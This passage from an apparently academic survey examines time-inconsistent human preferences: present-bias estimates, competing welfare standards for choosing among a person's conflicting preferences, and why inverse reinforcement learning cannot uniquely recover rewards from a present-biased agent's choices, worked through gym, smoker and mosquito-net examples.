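The theorem also separates two kinds of short horizon. A tenant who will move out on 1 June and doesn't care what happens to the garden afterwards has a fixed end date. Her horizon gets shorter as June approaches, but she never has a reason to revise her plans. A person who always looks two steps ahead has a horizon that moves with her, so she keeps seeing new rewards that can change her plans. The smoker who counts only today's reward is a special case. She is as short-sighted as possible but still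 consistent, because her discounting is exponential with γ = 0.

Lattimore and Hutter also describe a diner who prefers pizza to pasta but dislikes eating the same thing twice in a row. On Monday she eats pizza and plans to have pasta on Tuesday, and she does, so her plan stays the same even though her choices vary. An observer who left the previous night's dinner out of the state could easily misread her taste for variety as indecision. Evans and colleagues included a wish for variety among the rival explanations in their restaurant experiments.

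Tastes can also change unexpectedly. *Time Preferences*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, gives the example of someone who has just eaten a salad and so wants a burger today, but would choose a salad for next week. Changes like this should push people towards the immediate option about as often as away from it. In an experiment described in the slides, the choices of thirsty people leaned one way: 60% preferred juice now to twice as much in five minutes, but only 30% preferred the smaller amount when the choice was between 20 and 25 minutes. (This compares two delays, so it does not show anyone abandoning a plan.)

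New information is the hardest cause of a reversal to exclude. A woman who plans to exercise and then goes home may have sprained her ankle, and an experimenter can't observe everything she learns after making the plan. In *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, Strack and Taubinsky (2026) study experiments in which people choose in advance and choose again later. They show that, for a broad class of preferences, such choices rule out time consistency only if people *always* reverse their ranking of some pair of options, a pattern experimenters rarely observe.

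Frequent reversals do not prove that a person is time-inconsistent. Suppose a person is tired on 70% of days, when exercising is worth 1 less to her than going home, and fresh on the other 30%, when it is worth 5 more. If she had to decide in advance, she would choose to exercise, because it is worth 0.8 more on average. If she can decide on the day, she goes home 70% of the time, yet her preferences are consistent. Strack and Taubinsky show that the experimenter can detect time inconsistency if people put a price on the options. The price she names in advance for exercising instead of going home should equal the average of the prices she names on the day. If it is reliably higher, fatigue alone cannot explain the difference.

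### How present-biased people are

Most of the recent estimates of the present-bias factor come from experiments in which people divide money or work between dates. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) combined 220 estimates from 28 articles that used one such method, the convex time budget. Participants split a budget between an earlier and a later date at various interest rates, and the experimenters fitted the quasi-hyperbolic model to their choices.

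About 77% of the estimates of b were below 1, which indicates present bias. In their 2019 working paper, Imai and colleagues put the average b at about 0.95 overall, 0.98 for money and 0.88 for tedious work. The figure for money was not statistically different from 1. They also found signs that researchers were somewhat more likely to report results that showed present bias. Two ways of correcting for this put the estimate for work at 0.90 to 0.93, but a third put it at 0.99, so the evidence from those studies was not very secure.

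*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) covered 86 studies and found a stronger bias. Its estimate of b for money, corrected for selective reporting, is 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 0.97). For other rewards the estimate is 0.75 (0.64 to 0.86), with no sign of selective reporting. The bias for work lies between those for money and for rewards such as consumption. These intervals describe uncertainty about the average, and individual people vary more widely.

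An average b of 0.75 can reverse close decisions but not lopsided ones. If γ is close to 1 over a day or two, a person with that b will plan to do any chore whose benefit exceeds its cost, but when the time comes, she will put it off unless the benefit is at least a third larger than the cost. With quasi-hyperbolic discounting and γ = 1, she would still exercise in the gym example, because a reversal there requires b below 0.53. With a b of 0.94 for money, she would wait until tomorrow for the $110, which would be worth about $103 to her today.

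### Doubts about the measurements

The theory concerns when people enjoy things, which can differ from when they receive money. A participant who gets $100 today can spend it next month, and one who has to wait can spend her savings in the meantime, so participants' choices may reveal more about their finances than about their discounting. A participant may also prefer money today because she doubts that the experimenter will pay later, or because collecting it later would mean another trip, and either reason would look like present bias. Experimenters have tried to prevent this by handing out their business cards and by splitting the participation fee across both dates, so that everyone has to collect two payments anyway.

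In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) avoided these problems by having participants allocate real work over several weeks, alongside a companion study of money. They found very little time inconsistency for money but significant present bias for work. This difference is the main reason to think that studies of money understate the bias, since unpleasant work is hard to store or borrow.

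The precautions in money experiments may also have hidden some of the bias. *How Soon is Now?*, which reports a laboratory experiment in Kenya, notes that some experimenters paid even the "immediate" reward a few hours later to make early and late payments equally inconvenient. Imai and colleagues found stronger present bias in studies that paid by the end of the session than in those that promised payment within the day.

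Work experiments may have a similar flaw. They often ask participants to make many decisions and then carry out one at random, so no single decision is certain to have consequences. Reddinger (2025) had workers allocate 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared what they chose two days ahead with what they chose when the work was imminent. The measured present bias was far greater when a decision was certain to be carried out. If that result holds up, the averages above are too close to 1. These averages also don't show that the quasi-hyperbolic formula is right, because the researchers assumed it to estimate b.

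### Whether people foresee their own reversals

Experiments that measure only the present-bias parameter b cannot distinguish a naive person from a sophisticated one. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, therefore asked people to predict their own choices. Over three consecutive days, 115 online participants chose how much typing to do at different pay rates, both for the same day and for later days, and predicted what they would choose when the later days came. All payments arrived on the third day, so the researchers could separate the effect of delaying work from that of delaying money.

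Participants chose about 14% fewer tasks for the same day than for a future day, and predicted a gap of about 10%. Estimates of b for work were between 0.70 and 0.79, while participants seemed to attribute to themselves a b between 0.80 and 0.88. For money, the average b was indistinguishable from 1, but roughly equal numbers of people were biased towards the present and towards the future. The sample was small and the stakes were low (participants earned about 35p a day for the typing), so the exact figures are less convincing than the pattern.

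Most participants knew which way they would err but not by how much, so they matched neither the naive nor the sophisticated agent. Such a person can behave like either type. Suppose her real b is 0.75, she believes it is 0.84, γ is 1, and the benefit of exercise in the gym example is 20 instead of 30. At the door, exercising would be worth −16 + 0.75 × 20 = −1 to her, so she would go home. But she expects it to be worth −16 + 0.84 × 20 = 0.8, so she buys the membership and wastes it, as a naive agent would. If the benefit is 18, she expects exercising to be worth −0.9, correctly predicts that she would go home, and doesn't buy the membership, as a sophisticated agent would.

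## Which of a person's conflicting preferences is the intended objective

An observer could know all of the gym member's rewards, and exactly how she discounts them, without knowing whether she would be better off exercising. She prefers exercising to going home when she buys the membership, but prefers going home when she reaches the door. Skalse and Abate point out that when preferences are time-inconsistent, there is no unambiguous sense in which one policy is better than another. Regret is ambiguous too, because its size depends on whether one uses her discount weights from when she buys the membership or from when she reaches the door.

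At both moments, exercising has a reward of -16 for her and its benefits have a reward of 30; only the weights she gives them change. Some proposed answers therefore keep one reward function and differ over which discount function to pair with it. Others drop the idea of a single objective.

### One last cigarette

A smoker gains 1 unit of utility from each cigarette on the day she smokes it and loses 1.2 to ill health the next day. She discounts quasi-hyperbolically, with γ = 1 and a present-bias factor b of 0.75. Today's cigarette is worth 1 − 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.1, so she smokes it. Tomorrow's is worth 0.75 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.15, so she plans to quit tomorrow. The next day, the same calculation applies, so she smokes again.

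O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, judge such a person by her long-run preferences. They imagine a period before the first decision, in which she has nothing to choose and weighs all later periods equally. By this standard, each cigarette is worth −0.2, so she should quit today. In the quasi-hyperbolic model, this means setting b to 1. They find this standard natural because they use present bias to represent self-control problems, in which people pursue immediate gratification day after day. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, acknowledge that economists have not agreed on a criterion, but conjecture that the profession will eventually regard this as the best single one.

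Another answer is to use the person's preferences when she first makes a plan. Rasmusen (2012) describes a model by Gruber and Kőszegi that applies this standard to show how cigarette taxes can make smokers better off. The standard resembles the long-run view, but the person's preferences when she first plans are also present-biased. A smoker's best plan today is to have one last cigarette and then quit. If the observer arrives tomorrow instead, her best plan will be to have one last cigarette then.

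The evaluation date also matters in the gym example if the membership costs 3 instead of 1. On the day she can buy it, buying and exercising is worth −3 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1, so she should stay away. A day earlier, the same plan was worth −3/2 − 16/3 + 30/4 ≈ 0.67, so she should join. The long-run view avoids this problem, but it is harder to define for a hyperbolic discounter, who has no b to remove. Her weights on the three days become more nearly equal the further in advance she evaluates the plan, so one could add up the rewards, which gives 11. But this treats her as equally patient at all times, when she is that patient only about the distant future.

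The long-run view also assumes that present bias is a fault. Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, argue that a properly forward-looking person cares about her overall well-being in every future period, and is therefore necessarily time-inconsistent. Suppose her well-being today is today's reward, plus 0.5 times tomorrow's well-being, plus 0.1 times her well-being the day after. Tomorrow's reward then has a weight of 0.5. The following day's reward has a weight of 0.35, made up of 0.1 directly and 0.5 × 0.5 through tomorrow's well-being. The first day of delay therefore removes 50% of a reward's value, while the second removes only 30% of what remains. She will reverse some of her plans as a result, but it would be odd to call her concern for her future well-being a lapse of self-control.

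### What every self would accept

Economists often treat a person at each date as a separate self with her own preferences. They can then compare plans using the Pareto criterion, which they normally apply to groups of people: one plan is better than another if at least one self prefers it and no self prefers the other.

This criterion settles some questions. Over a month, all of the smoker's selves prefer never smoking to smoking daily. Today's self gains 0.1 from her own cigarette but loses 0.15 from each later one, and every later self also starts the day with the harm from the previous day's cigarette. The criterion also ranks buying a gym membership and not using it below never buying one, since the woman at the start prefers not to buy and her later selves lose nothing if she doesn't. But it doesn't rank one last cigarette against none, because today's self wants it and it harms tomorrow's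 self. It also doesn't rank exercising against staying at home, because the woman at the door objects to exercising.

O'Donoghue and Rabin consider the criterion too strong, because a single dissenting self can block a plan that nearly all the others much prefer. In many of the worst cases, though, no self dissents. Suppose a tax return takes a person 10 units of effort today and 4% more each day she leaves it. With b = 0.95, tomorrow's effort always seems slightly smaller than today's (0.95 × 1.04 = 0.988), so if she is naive, she postpones it daily. After 30 days it takes 32 units. Her first self would have preferred to do it at once for 10, and her later selves would have had nothing to do. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that naive procrastinators can suffer nearly the largest loss a problem allows, however close b is to 1.

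Another difficulty is that the criterion usually assumes each self ignores the past. A smoker might look back fondly tomorrow on today's cigarette, and so might not object to it. Her choices could not reveal this, because by then she can't change whether she smoked it.

### Choices that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank options without deciding which of a person's preferences are real. They call one option unambiguously chosen over another if the person never picks the second when the first is available, regardless of the timing of the choice, the default option, or any other circumstance that may affect the choice but that an adviser would ignore in judging the outcome. They prove that this relation has no cycles, and that no other relation that always respects the person's choices can rank more options.

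The unambiguous choice relation often ranks very few options. The smoker would commit to never smoking if the alternative were smoking daily, but if she decides each morning, she ends up smoking daily. The relation therefore doesn't rank these two options, even though all her selves would agree about them. It ranks even fewer over long horizons. Suppose b is 0.95 per day, γ is 1 and no reward is negative. By one of Bernheim and Rangel's theorems, if two rewards would both arrive in 30 days, she unambiguously chooses the larger only if it is more than 4.4 times the smaller. Otherwise, some sequence of decisions along the way would lead her to the smaller one.

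Bernheim and Rangel suggest excluding choices that rest on a misunderstanding of the options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only left, but this doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. The naive gym member's purchase might be excluded too, since she wrongly predicts that she will use the membership. Bernheim and Rangel also cite evidence from neuroscience that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward in response to cues associated with the drug. If this applies to the smoker, the cigarettes she smokes after smelling someone else's would not count, but a decision to lock hers away might.

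They also consider counting only decisions that settle a whole plan at once. For ordinary problems of saving and spending, they prove that the best plan is then exactly the one the person prefers at the first moment. The smoker, for example, would choose today to have one last cigarette rather than none, and her self tomorrow, who would choose differently, never gets to choose. Her first preference prevails because there is no evidence of what she prefers later, which is a weak reason to let it override her later preferences.

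### What she would want if she knew more

Perhaps the intended objective is what the person would want if she were well informed and had thought it over. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a partial solution to the problem of changing preferences. It works well for the smoker who falsely believes that abstaining will never free her, since she would want to quit if she knew the truth.

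Knowing her rewards and discount function doesn't settle what the gym member should do, because she may already know both and still change her mind at the door. Some economists therefore add complete self-control to the list of ideal conditions. But self-control here means acting on the earlier preference, so they are assuming that the earlier preference is the right one.

Suppose a man plans on Monday to spend Friday evening doing his accounts, but on Friday some friends call and he goes out. His choices have the same pattern as the gym member's, but he is glad he went, and when he does stay in, he regrets being so prudent. The long-run view would normally treat his evening out as a lapse, and it was one by the preferences he had on Monday. Bernheim and Rangel describe both sides of this dispute. Some hold that people judge better away from temptation, and others that people appreciate a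 reward properly only in the moment. Choices alone are not enough to determine which view is right.

He may also enjoy that the evening was unplanned. In that case he hasn't reversed a preference, because an unplanned evening out is a different outcome from a planned one. The reward function could include this if the state recorded whether he had made plans. An assistant that left it out might infer that he likes evenings out in general and schedule one every Friday, which would remove the spontaneity he enjoyed.

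Present bias can even cause excessive prudence. In an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin, a student with b = 0.5 has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. It will be worth 12 to her later if she writes it on Friday and 18 otherwise. While writing, she misses sport on television that is worth 3 to her on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. Saturday is best in the long run, with a net value of 10. A sophisticated student knows that on Saturday she would put the paper off until Sunday, for a net value of 5, so she writes it on Friday and gets 9. If she later regrets having been so careful, her regret is consistent with her long-run preferences, which rank Saturday above Friday.

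### Commitments and regret as evidence

A smoker's decision to pay to have her cigarettes locked away is weaker evidence of which preference she endorses than it seems. She has to arrange the lock before the temptation arises, so her decision shows what she wants when she isn't tempted, which the observer already knew. Bernheim and Rangel make this point about any decision over whether to choose earlier or later. One could give such a decision special authority only by appealing to a higher-level decision, and so on without end.

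Choices made in advance are not neutral either. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment in which workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. They were more likely to choose unhealthy snacks, whatever the delivery time, if they decided in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry. A commitment may therefore partly reflect how someone felt when they made it.

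People may also have other reasons for making what look like commitments. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of people who buy snacks in small packets although large ones are cheaper. They may be protecting themselves from overeating, or they may wrongly expect each time that they won't want many. Money locked in a savings scheme often earns a higher return, which would attract someone who sees no need for the lock. People may also commit themselves for the pleasure of anticipating the result. The absence of a commitment is weak evidence of what someone wants, since a naive person who wholeheartedly wants to quit sees no need for one.

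Regret has the opposite problem, because it comes when the pleasure is over. Suppose a cigarette had given the smoker 5 instead of 1. The next day she would still be suffering the harm of 1.2, and if she ignored past pleasures she would still wish she hadn't smoked it. Her regret therefore can't show that smoking it was a mistake. Regretting prudence is somewhat better evidence. The man who stayed in has finished his accounts and the evening he missed is over, so if he still wishes he had gone out, he must be giving weight to a pleasure he can no longer have. But Infante and colleagues note that people's judgements about their own lives depend on what they are attending to, and he might answer differently if someone asked him about his tax bill.

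Commitment and regret help distinguish a smoker who wants to quit from a contented one, who has no reason to pay for a lock on their cigarettes. They don't show how much weight the wish to quit should have against the wish to smoke.

### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues use the term "preference purification" for trying to work out what a person would have chosen if psychological distortions had not affected her reasoning. They examine a proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker in which a doctor must decide for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments. The doctor fits a model to the answers that allows for distorted probabilities and loss aversion, resets the parameters for those distortions to the values a standard rational agent would have, and then decides. Estimating b from someone's behaviour and setting it to 1 follows the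 same kind of procedure.

They object that this presupposes an inner rational agent, with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell. Their example is Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, intelligence, attention and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't determine which is better overall, he makes no error by taking the one at the front. Joe then has no hidden preference that the doctor or anyone else could uncover.

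Infante and colleagues argue against identifying the inner agent with the slow, reflective part of the mind that some psychologists distinguish from the fast, automatic part. They say the reflective part probably evolved later to support the automatic one, so there is no reason to expect it to produce a complete set of preferences by itself. They accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as paying more for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing. In that case, the standard of correctness does not depend on the customer's psychology. The driver who avoids a bridge because he wrongly believes it is closed makes a similar mistake, but the gym member's case is different because no fact about the gym shows how much weight she should give to next week.

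The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends a version of purification in which preferences are overall judgements based on reasons, and so can be mistaken. Infante and colleagues answer that good reasoning may leave some options unranked, as it does for SuperReasoner. They later acknowledge, in *'On the Econ within'* (2016), that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. Thoma (2020) considers their argument a powerful critique of an approach that many behavioural economists share.

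*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification differently, basing it on structural rationality instead of the quality of a person's reasoning. Structural rationality concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Purified preferences are then a coherent version of her existing ones, and the defence doesn't require a perfect reasoner inside her. This answers the psychological objection, but coherence alone doesn't determine which preference is the intended objective, since the gym member could become coherent by exercising as planned or by giving up the plan.

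*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents an impossibility result based on four axioms. It argues that approaches differ mainly in whether they assume that the preferences that count stay the same across contexts or that the consumer is sovereign. These assumptions conflict for the gym member because her choices vary with the time, so no fixed ranking can respect them all.

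The critique is strongest against the claim to have discovered a preference the person already had. Infante and colleagues accept that a doctor may turn a patient's inconsistent answers into a usable model, which they call "regularisation", as long as she doesn't present the result as what the patient really wanted. An IRL system could do the same, but its designers would then have supplied part of the objective themselves.

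### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that AI systems that help people across many areas of life should not target preferences at all. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons when they face a decision, and sometimes the values are too different to weigh against each other. In one of their examples, a person can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option without being indifferent, but a reward function has to give one option a higher value or give both the same value.

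They also distinguish learning what one wants from changing one's values. A person who takes up a new way of life or adapts to an addictive environment may develop preferences that are no better informed than her earlier ones. A system that serves her current preferences may end up manipulating them. Combining her preferences from different times requires weighting her past, present and future selves, as in the gym member's case but over a lifetime.

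Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that such a system should instead follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate. One standard might be for the assistant to remind the gym member of her plan and then leave the decision to her. The assistant wouldn't need to know which of her preferences is authoritative, but it would still need to know what she planned and roughly what she cares about, which takes some inference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a journey, in which people are usually willing to trade one value off against another.

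### What is left to infer

| Standard | What the observer has to find out | Single objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run view | Rewards and γ, separated from b | Yes |
| First planning moment | Rewards and the whole discount function | Yes, once someone fixes the date |
| Acceptable to every self | The same, plus each self's attitude to the past | No, only a partial ranking |
| Choices that never conflict | What she would choose in every relevant situation | No, and no reward function |
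| Informed and reflective | Rewards, beliefs and the outcome of reflection | Only where reflection settles the matter |

The inference problem is well defined whether the intended objective is the person's long-run view or their preferences at the first planning moment. Both require the same reward function, so an observer could recover it first and choose between them later. If every self must agree, there is still a reward function to recover, but regret is a separate loss for each self instead of a single number.

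Under Bernheim and Rangel's standard, the question of whether inverse reinforcement learning can recover the objective doesn't arise, because the ranking comes directly from choices. If the standard is informed preferences, the question also doesn't arise where reflection leaves the options unranked, but it does arise where the person's only error is a false belief.

The observer cannot determine from any of this which standard to adopt. The smoker and the man who goes out on Fridays could have the same b, and an assistant that set b to 1 for both would help the smoker quit but would also keep the man at home doing his accounts.

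## What the choices of a time-inconsistent agent reveal

To correct for a person's present bias, an observer has to infer her rewards from choices she made with one discount function and then evaluate those rewards with another, because keeping her own discount function would reproduce the bias. Skalse and Abate prove that this can fail even if the observer has unlimited data and knows exactly how she discounts. Her behaviour fits several reward functions, and these can have different optimal policies once the discounting changes.

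### Potential shaping without exponential discounting

In Skalse and Abate's Boltzmann versions of the naive, sophisticated and resolute agents, the value of an action (its Q value) is its immediate reward plus a weighted sum of the rewards the agent expects to follow. As under exponential discounting, the agent's behaviour depends only on the differences between Q values in the same state.

Two reward functions therefore lead a naive agent to the same policy exactly when her Q values under them satisfy

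Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

for some potential Φ. Skalse and Abate call this naive potential shaping, and they define sophisticated potential shaping in the same way from the sophisticated agent's Q values. Their Theorem 5 shows that every reward function has a counterpart of each kind for every choice of Φ. Theorems 6 and 7 show that a sophisticated or naive agent's policy determines her reward function up to these changes and no further. They have no such result for the resolute agent, because her policy can vary over time.

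Under exponential discounting, the new reward for a step depends only on the potentials of the two states it connects. There is no such formula here, and one has to work backwards from the end of the task. Once the rewards in the later states are fixed, the new reward for an earlier action is

R₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s) − W₂(s, a)

where W₂ is the discounted value, under the new rewards, of what the agent expects to follow.

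### Two women at the gym

In the gym example, a naive woman with the discount function 1/(1 + t) can buy a membership, then exercise, then enjoy the benefits. Her reward function is R-fitness. R-ache is the reward function of a different naive woman, who likes owning a membership and enjoys exercise but suffers for it afterwards.

| State | Action | R-fitness | Q under R-fitness | R-ache | Q under R-ache |
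|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Buy | −1 | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Start | Go home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Door | Exercise | −16 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 | 4 | 4 − 10/2 = −1 |
| Door | Go home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Afterwards | Feel the effects | 30 | 30 | −10 | −10 |

The two women have the same Q values in every state that offers a choice. With β = 1, both buy a membership 73% of the time and, once they have one, exercise 27% of the time. Their Q values differ only in the last state, where only one action is available, so their behavior there gives no information about those values.

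Without discounting, the first woman should buy the membership and exercise, for a total of −1 − 16 + 30 = 13. The second would get 1 + 4 − 10 = −5 from doing that, so she should buy the membership and go home, for a total of 1. If R-fitness is true and an assistant infers R-ache, it will steer her towards buying the membership and going home, for a total of −1 instead of 13.

R-ache adds 20 to the reward for exercising and subtracts 40 from the reward afterwards. At the door, the later reward has half the weight of the earlier one, so the changes cancel. At the start, the weights are 1/2 and 1/3, so the plan to exercise loses 40/3 − 20/2, or about 3.3. Buying would then be worth −1, so its reward has to rise by 2 to bring it back to 1. If she discounted exponentially with γ = 0.5, the weights at the start would be 1/2 and 1/4, the changes would cancel there too, and the reward for buying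 would not need to change.

For a sophisticated woman, the reward for buying stays at −1. She expects to go home from the door under either reward function, so buying is worth −1 to her under both, and the other Q values are as in the table. Without discounting, she should buy and exercise under R-fitness, but under this version of R-ache she should stay away from the gym altogether. (If she also foresees her own random errors, like the sophisticated agent that Evans and colleagues model, a reward of about −0.1 for buying gives the same match.)

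An observer can instead judge the naive woman by her preferences at the first planning moment, keeping her discount function, but still can't tell from her choices whether she changed her mind. By her weights at that moment, the best plan is to buy and exercise under R-fitness, and to buy and go home under R-ache. Each plan is worth 1 under its own reward function. So when she goes home after buying, she has abandoned her plan if R-fitness is true and carried it out if R-ache is true.

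### Why the first step of delay matters

Theorem 9 shows how general the problem is. Let d₁ be the discount function that produced the behaviour and d₂ the one the observer wants to apply. The theorem covers every case in which the following condition fails:

d₁(1)/d₁(0) = d₂(1)/d₂(0)

Each side is the fraction of a reward's value that remains after one step of delay. Since d(0) is always 1, the two sides equal d₁(1) and d₂(1). If they differ, every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour under d₁ and different behaviour under d₂. If d₂ is exponential, some counterpart also has a different optimal policy. This holds for any task that ends within a fixed number of steps and has at least one state, other than the end, whose probability depends on the person's actions.

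The proof uses the same trade as the gym example. Add x to the reward for every step into some state, and subtract x/d₁(1) from the reward for every action out of it. A person who discounts with d₁ sees no change in the value of entering that state. For a person who discounts with d₂, the value changes by

x − x × d₂(1)/d₁(1)

which is zero only if d₁(1) and d₂(1) are equal. Since x can be any number, the change can be large enough to reverse the decision. In the gym example, x is 20, d₁(1) is 1/2 and the observer's d₂(1) is 1, so the change is −20. Without discounting, exercising beats going home by 14 under R-fitness and so loses by 6 under R-ache. Skalse and Abate apply the trade to a state that the person's earlier decisions cannot affect, which spares them the adjustment to the reward for buying. (For resolute agents, this argument works only for choices made at the first step, because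 their later weights fall by different proportions. The theorem is on firmer ground for naive and sophisticated agents.)

For a quasi-hyperbolic discounter, the fraction remaining after one step is bγ. The long-run view sets b to 1, which changes the fraction to γ. So the condition fails whenever someone is present-biased and the observer wants to remove the bias.

Two discount functions can agree on the first step and still differ later. The hyperbolic function 1/(1 + t) and an exponential function with γ = 0.5 both halve a reward after one step, but after two steps the hyperbolic function leaves 1/3 of it and the exponential leaves 1/4. Theorem 8 covers such pairs, but it guarantees a problem only in some task, not in nearly all of them. For example, suppose a person chooses between a reward now and one in two steps, and we raise the immediate reward by 1 and the delayed one by 3. A hyperbolic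 discounter's preference doesn't change, because the delayed increase is worth 3/3 = 1 now. To an exponential discounter it is worth only 0.75, so the delayed option becomes less attractive by comparison.

The same theorems apply to a time-consistent person with a γ of 0.5 if the observer evaluates her rewards with a γ of 0.9. But an observer can usually keep a consistent person's discount factor, and then the ambiguity does no harm in the same environment. Keeping a present-biased person's discounting would also keep the bias.

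### How extreme the wrong rewards have to be

The theorems assume that the observer watches a single environment and that rewards can take any value. The second assumption matters a great deal when the bias is mild. Suppose the gym member discounts quasi-hyperbolically with γ = 1, and the observer wants to set b to 1. If her b is 0.95, a reward function that fits her choices at the door but makes exercising the wrong action must give exercise a reward above 250 and its aftermath a reward below −250. Few people feel that strongly about exercise. If her b is 0.75, the thresholds are 26 and −26, which are about as large as the true rewards, so such a reward function is much harder to dismiss.

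A rough idea of her tastes can be enough to determine whether she should exercise. Let e be the reward for exercising and y the reward afterwards, with going home worth 0. In the original example, her choices at the door imply that e + y/2 = −1. Without discounting, she should exercise if e + y is positive, which is true exactly when e is below −2. An observer who knows only that she finds exercise more than slightly unpleasant can therefore conclude that she should do it.

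R-ache is a strange reward function for a gym but an ordinary one for a bar, where the pleasure comes first and the hangover later. An observer with sensible prior beliefs would therefore favour R-fitness at the gym and R-ache at the bar. Since the behaviour is the same in both places, the difference would come from those beliefs, which are likely to be least reliable for people with unusual tastes.

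### Making her wait longer for the benefits

Changing the environment can separate the two reward functions, as it does for the exponential discounters that Cao and colleagues study. For example, if the effects of exercise arrive one step later, after a day on which nothing happens, their weight at the door falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

| | Effects after one step | Effects after two steps | Chance of exercising (two steps) |
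|---|---|---|---|
| R-fitness | −16 + 30/2 = −1 | −16 + 30/3 = −6 | 0.2% |
| R-ache | 4 − 10/2 = −1 | 4 − 10/3 ≈ 0.67 | 66% |

The delay makes exercise less attractive to a woman who does it for the benefits and more attractive to one who dreads the aftermath. It also makes it possible to solve for the rewards. If R-fitness is true, the two environments give the equations e + y/2 = −1 and e + y/3 = −6, whose only solution is e = −16 and y = 30.

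With the longer delay, her decision to buy can show whether she is naive. In the original environment, a naive woman with R-fitness buys a membership 73% of the time. So does a sophisticated woman who does not intend to exercise but gets a reward of 1, rather than −1, from owning a membership. The longer delay makes the plan to exercise unappealing to the naive woman even at the start (−16/2 + 30/4 = −0.5), so buying is worth −1 to her and she does it only 27% of the time. The sophisticated woman still buys 73% of the time because she never planned to exercise.

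All this assumes that the extra day of waiting has zero value to her. If the observer dropped that assumption, a value of about −13.3 would make R-ache fit her choices at the door in both environments again.

### When the discount function is unknown as well

An observer who doesn't know how she discounts has to infer d, as well as e and y, from her choices at the door. Each new delay adds one equation, e + y × d(t) = the observed margin. If d can be any function, each delay also adds one unknown, the weight d(t). With n delays there are n equations and n + 2 unknowns, so adding delays never provides enough equations to determine all the unknowns.

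Two other observations would let the observer work out the weight she gives to effects at each delay. Her choice about exercise with no later effects reveals e, and her choice about exercise with immediate effects reveals e + y. But e + y is the undiscounted value of exercising, so an observer who could make the effects immediate would know whether she should exercise without working out the discount function.

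Assuming a formula for d reduces the number of unknowns. For a hyperbolic discounter with unknown k, three delays are enough. Under R-fitness, the margins after one, two and three steps are −1, −6 and −8.5, so they fall by 5 and then by 2.5. The ratio of the first fall to the second, (1 + 3k)/(1 + k), equals 2 only if k = 1.

A quasi-hyperbolic discounter's objective is harder to recover, because her present bias b and the value of her benefits y affect her choices at the door only through their product. Take γ = 0.9 and an exercise reward of −16. A woman with b = 0.5 and benefits worth 30 makes the same choices at the door as one with b = 1 and benefits worth 15, however long the benefits take to arrive. If they arrive after one step, exercise is worth −2.5 to both women at the door. By the long-run view, though, it is worth 11 to the present-biased woman and still −2.5 to the consistent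 one.

A binding choice made a day in advance distinguishes the present-biased woman from the consistent one. Committing to exercise tomorrow is worth 0.45 × (−16) + 0.405 × 30 = 4.95 to the present-biased woman, because the effort is now also in the future and she discounts it. For the consistent woman it is worth 0.9 × (−16) + 0.81 × 15 = −2.25. Because the choice is binding, it makes no difference whether the present-biased woman is naive or sophisticated.

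| What the observer knows about d | Unknowns | Choices that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | e, y | Two delays |
| It is hyperbolic | e, y, k | Three delays |
| It is quasi-hyperbolic | e, y, b, γ | Three delays (if γ is below 1) and one binding choice in advance |
| Nothing | e, y and a weight for each delay | Every delay, plus exercise with no effects and with immediate effects |

The table assumes that the observer knows β. Otherwise the units of the rewards remain open as well.

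### Variables that matter only for the future

Economists often have only records of past decisions and cannot lengthen a delay to see how choices change. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) study sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic agents. They first show that if the reward for one action is fixed in every state, then for any present-bias factor b and discount factor γ, exactly one reward function fits the observed choices. The choices alone therefore can't even show that someone is present-biased.

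The usual remedy is an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some variable affects a person's future but not her reward today. Suppose two households deciding whether to buy a mosquito net are alike except that one expects more malaria next season. That expectation doesn't make the net cheaper or more comfortable tonight, so if the worried household is more likely to buy, the difference must come from the weight it gives to the future. If the net's future benefit is worth 4 more to that household, and its log-odds of buying are higher by 2, then bγ is 2/4 = 0.5 (with β = 1).

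To use this method, the economist needs to know that the difference is worth 4. She can learn this from the person's choices in a final period, which depend only on current rewards. With two periods, she can then recover only the product bγ. To separate b from γ, she needs a third, earlier period, in which the person gives a reward two steps away a weight of bγ², provided the person gets it whatever they do in between. Comparing the person's responses to rewards one and two steps ahead gives γ, and therefore b.

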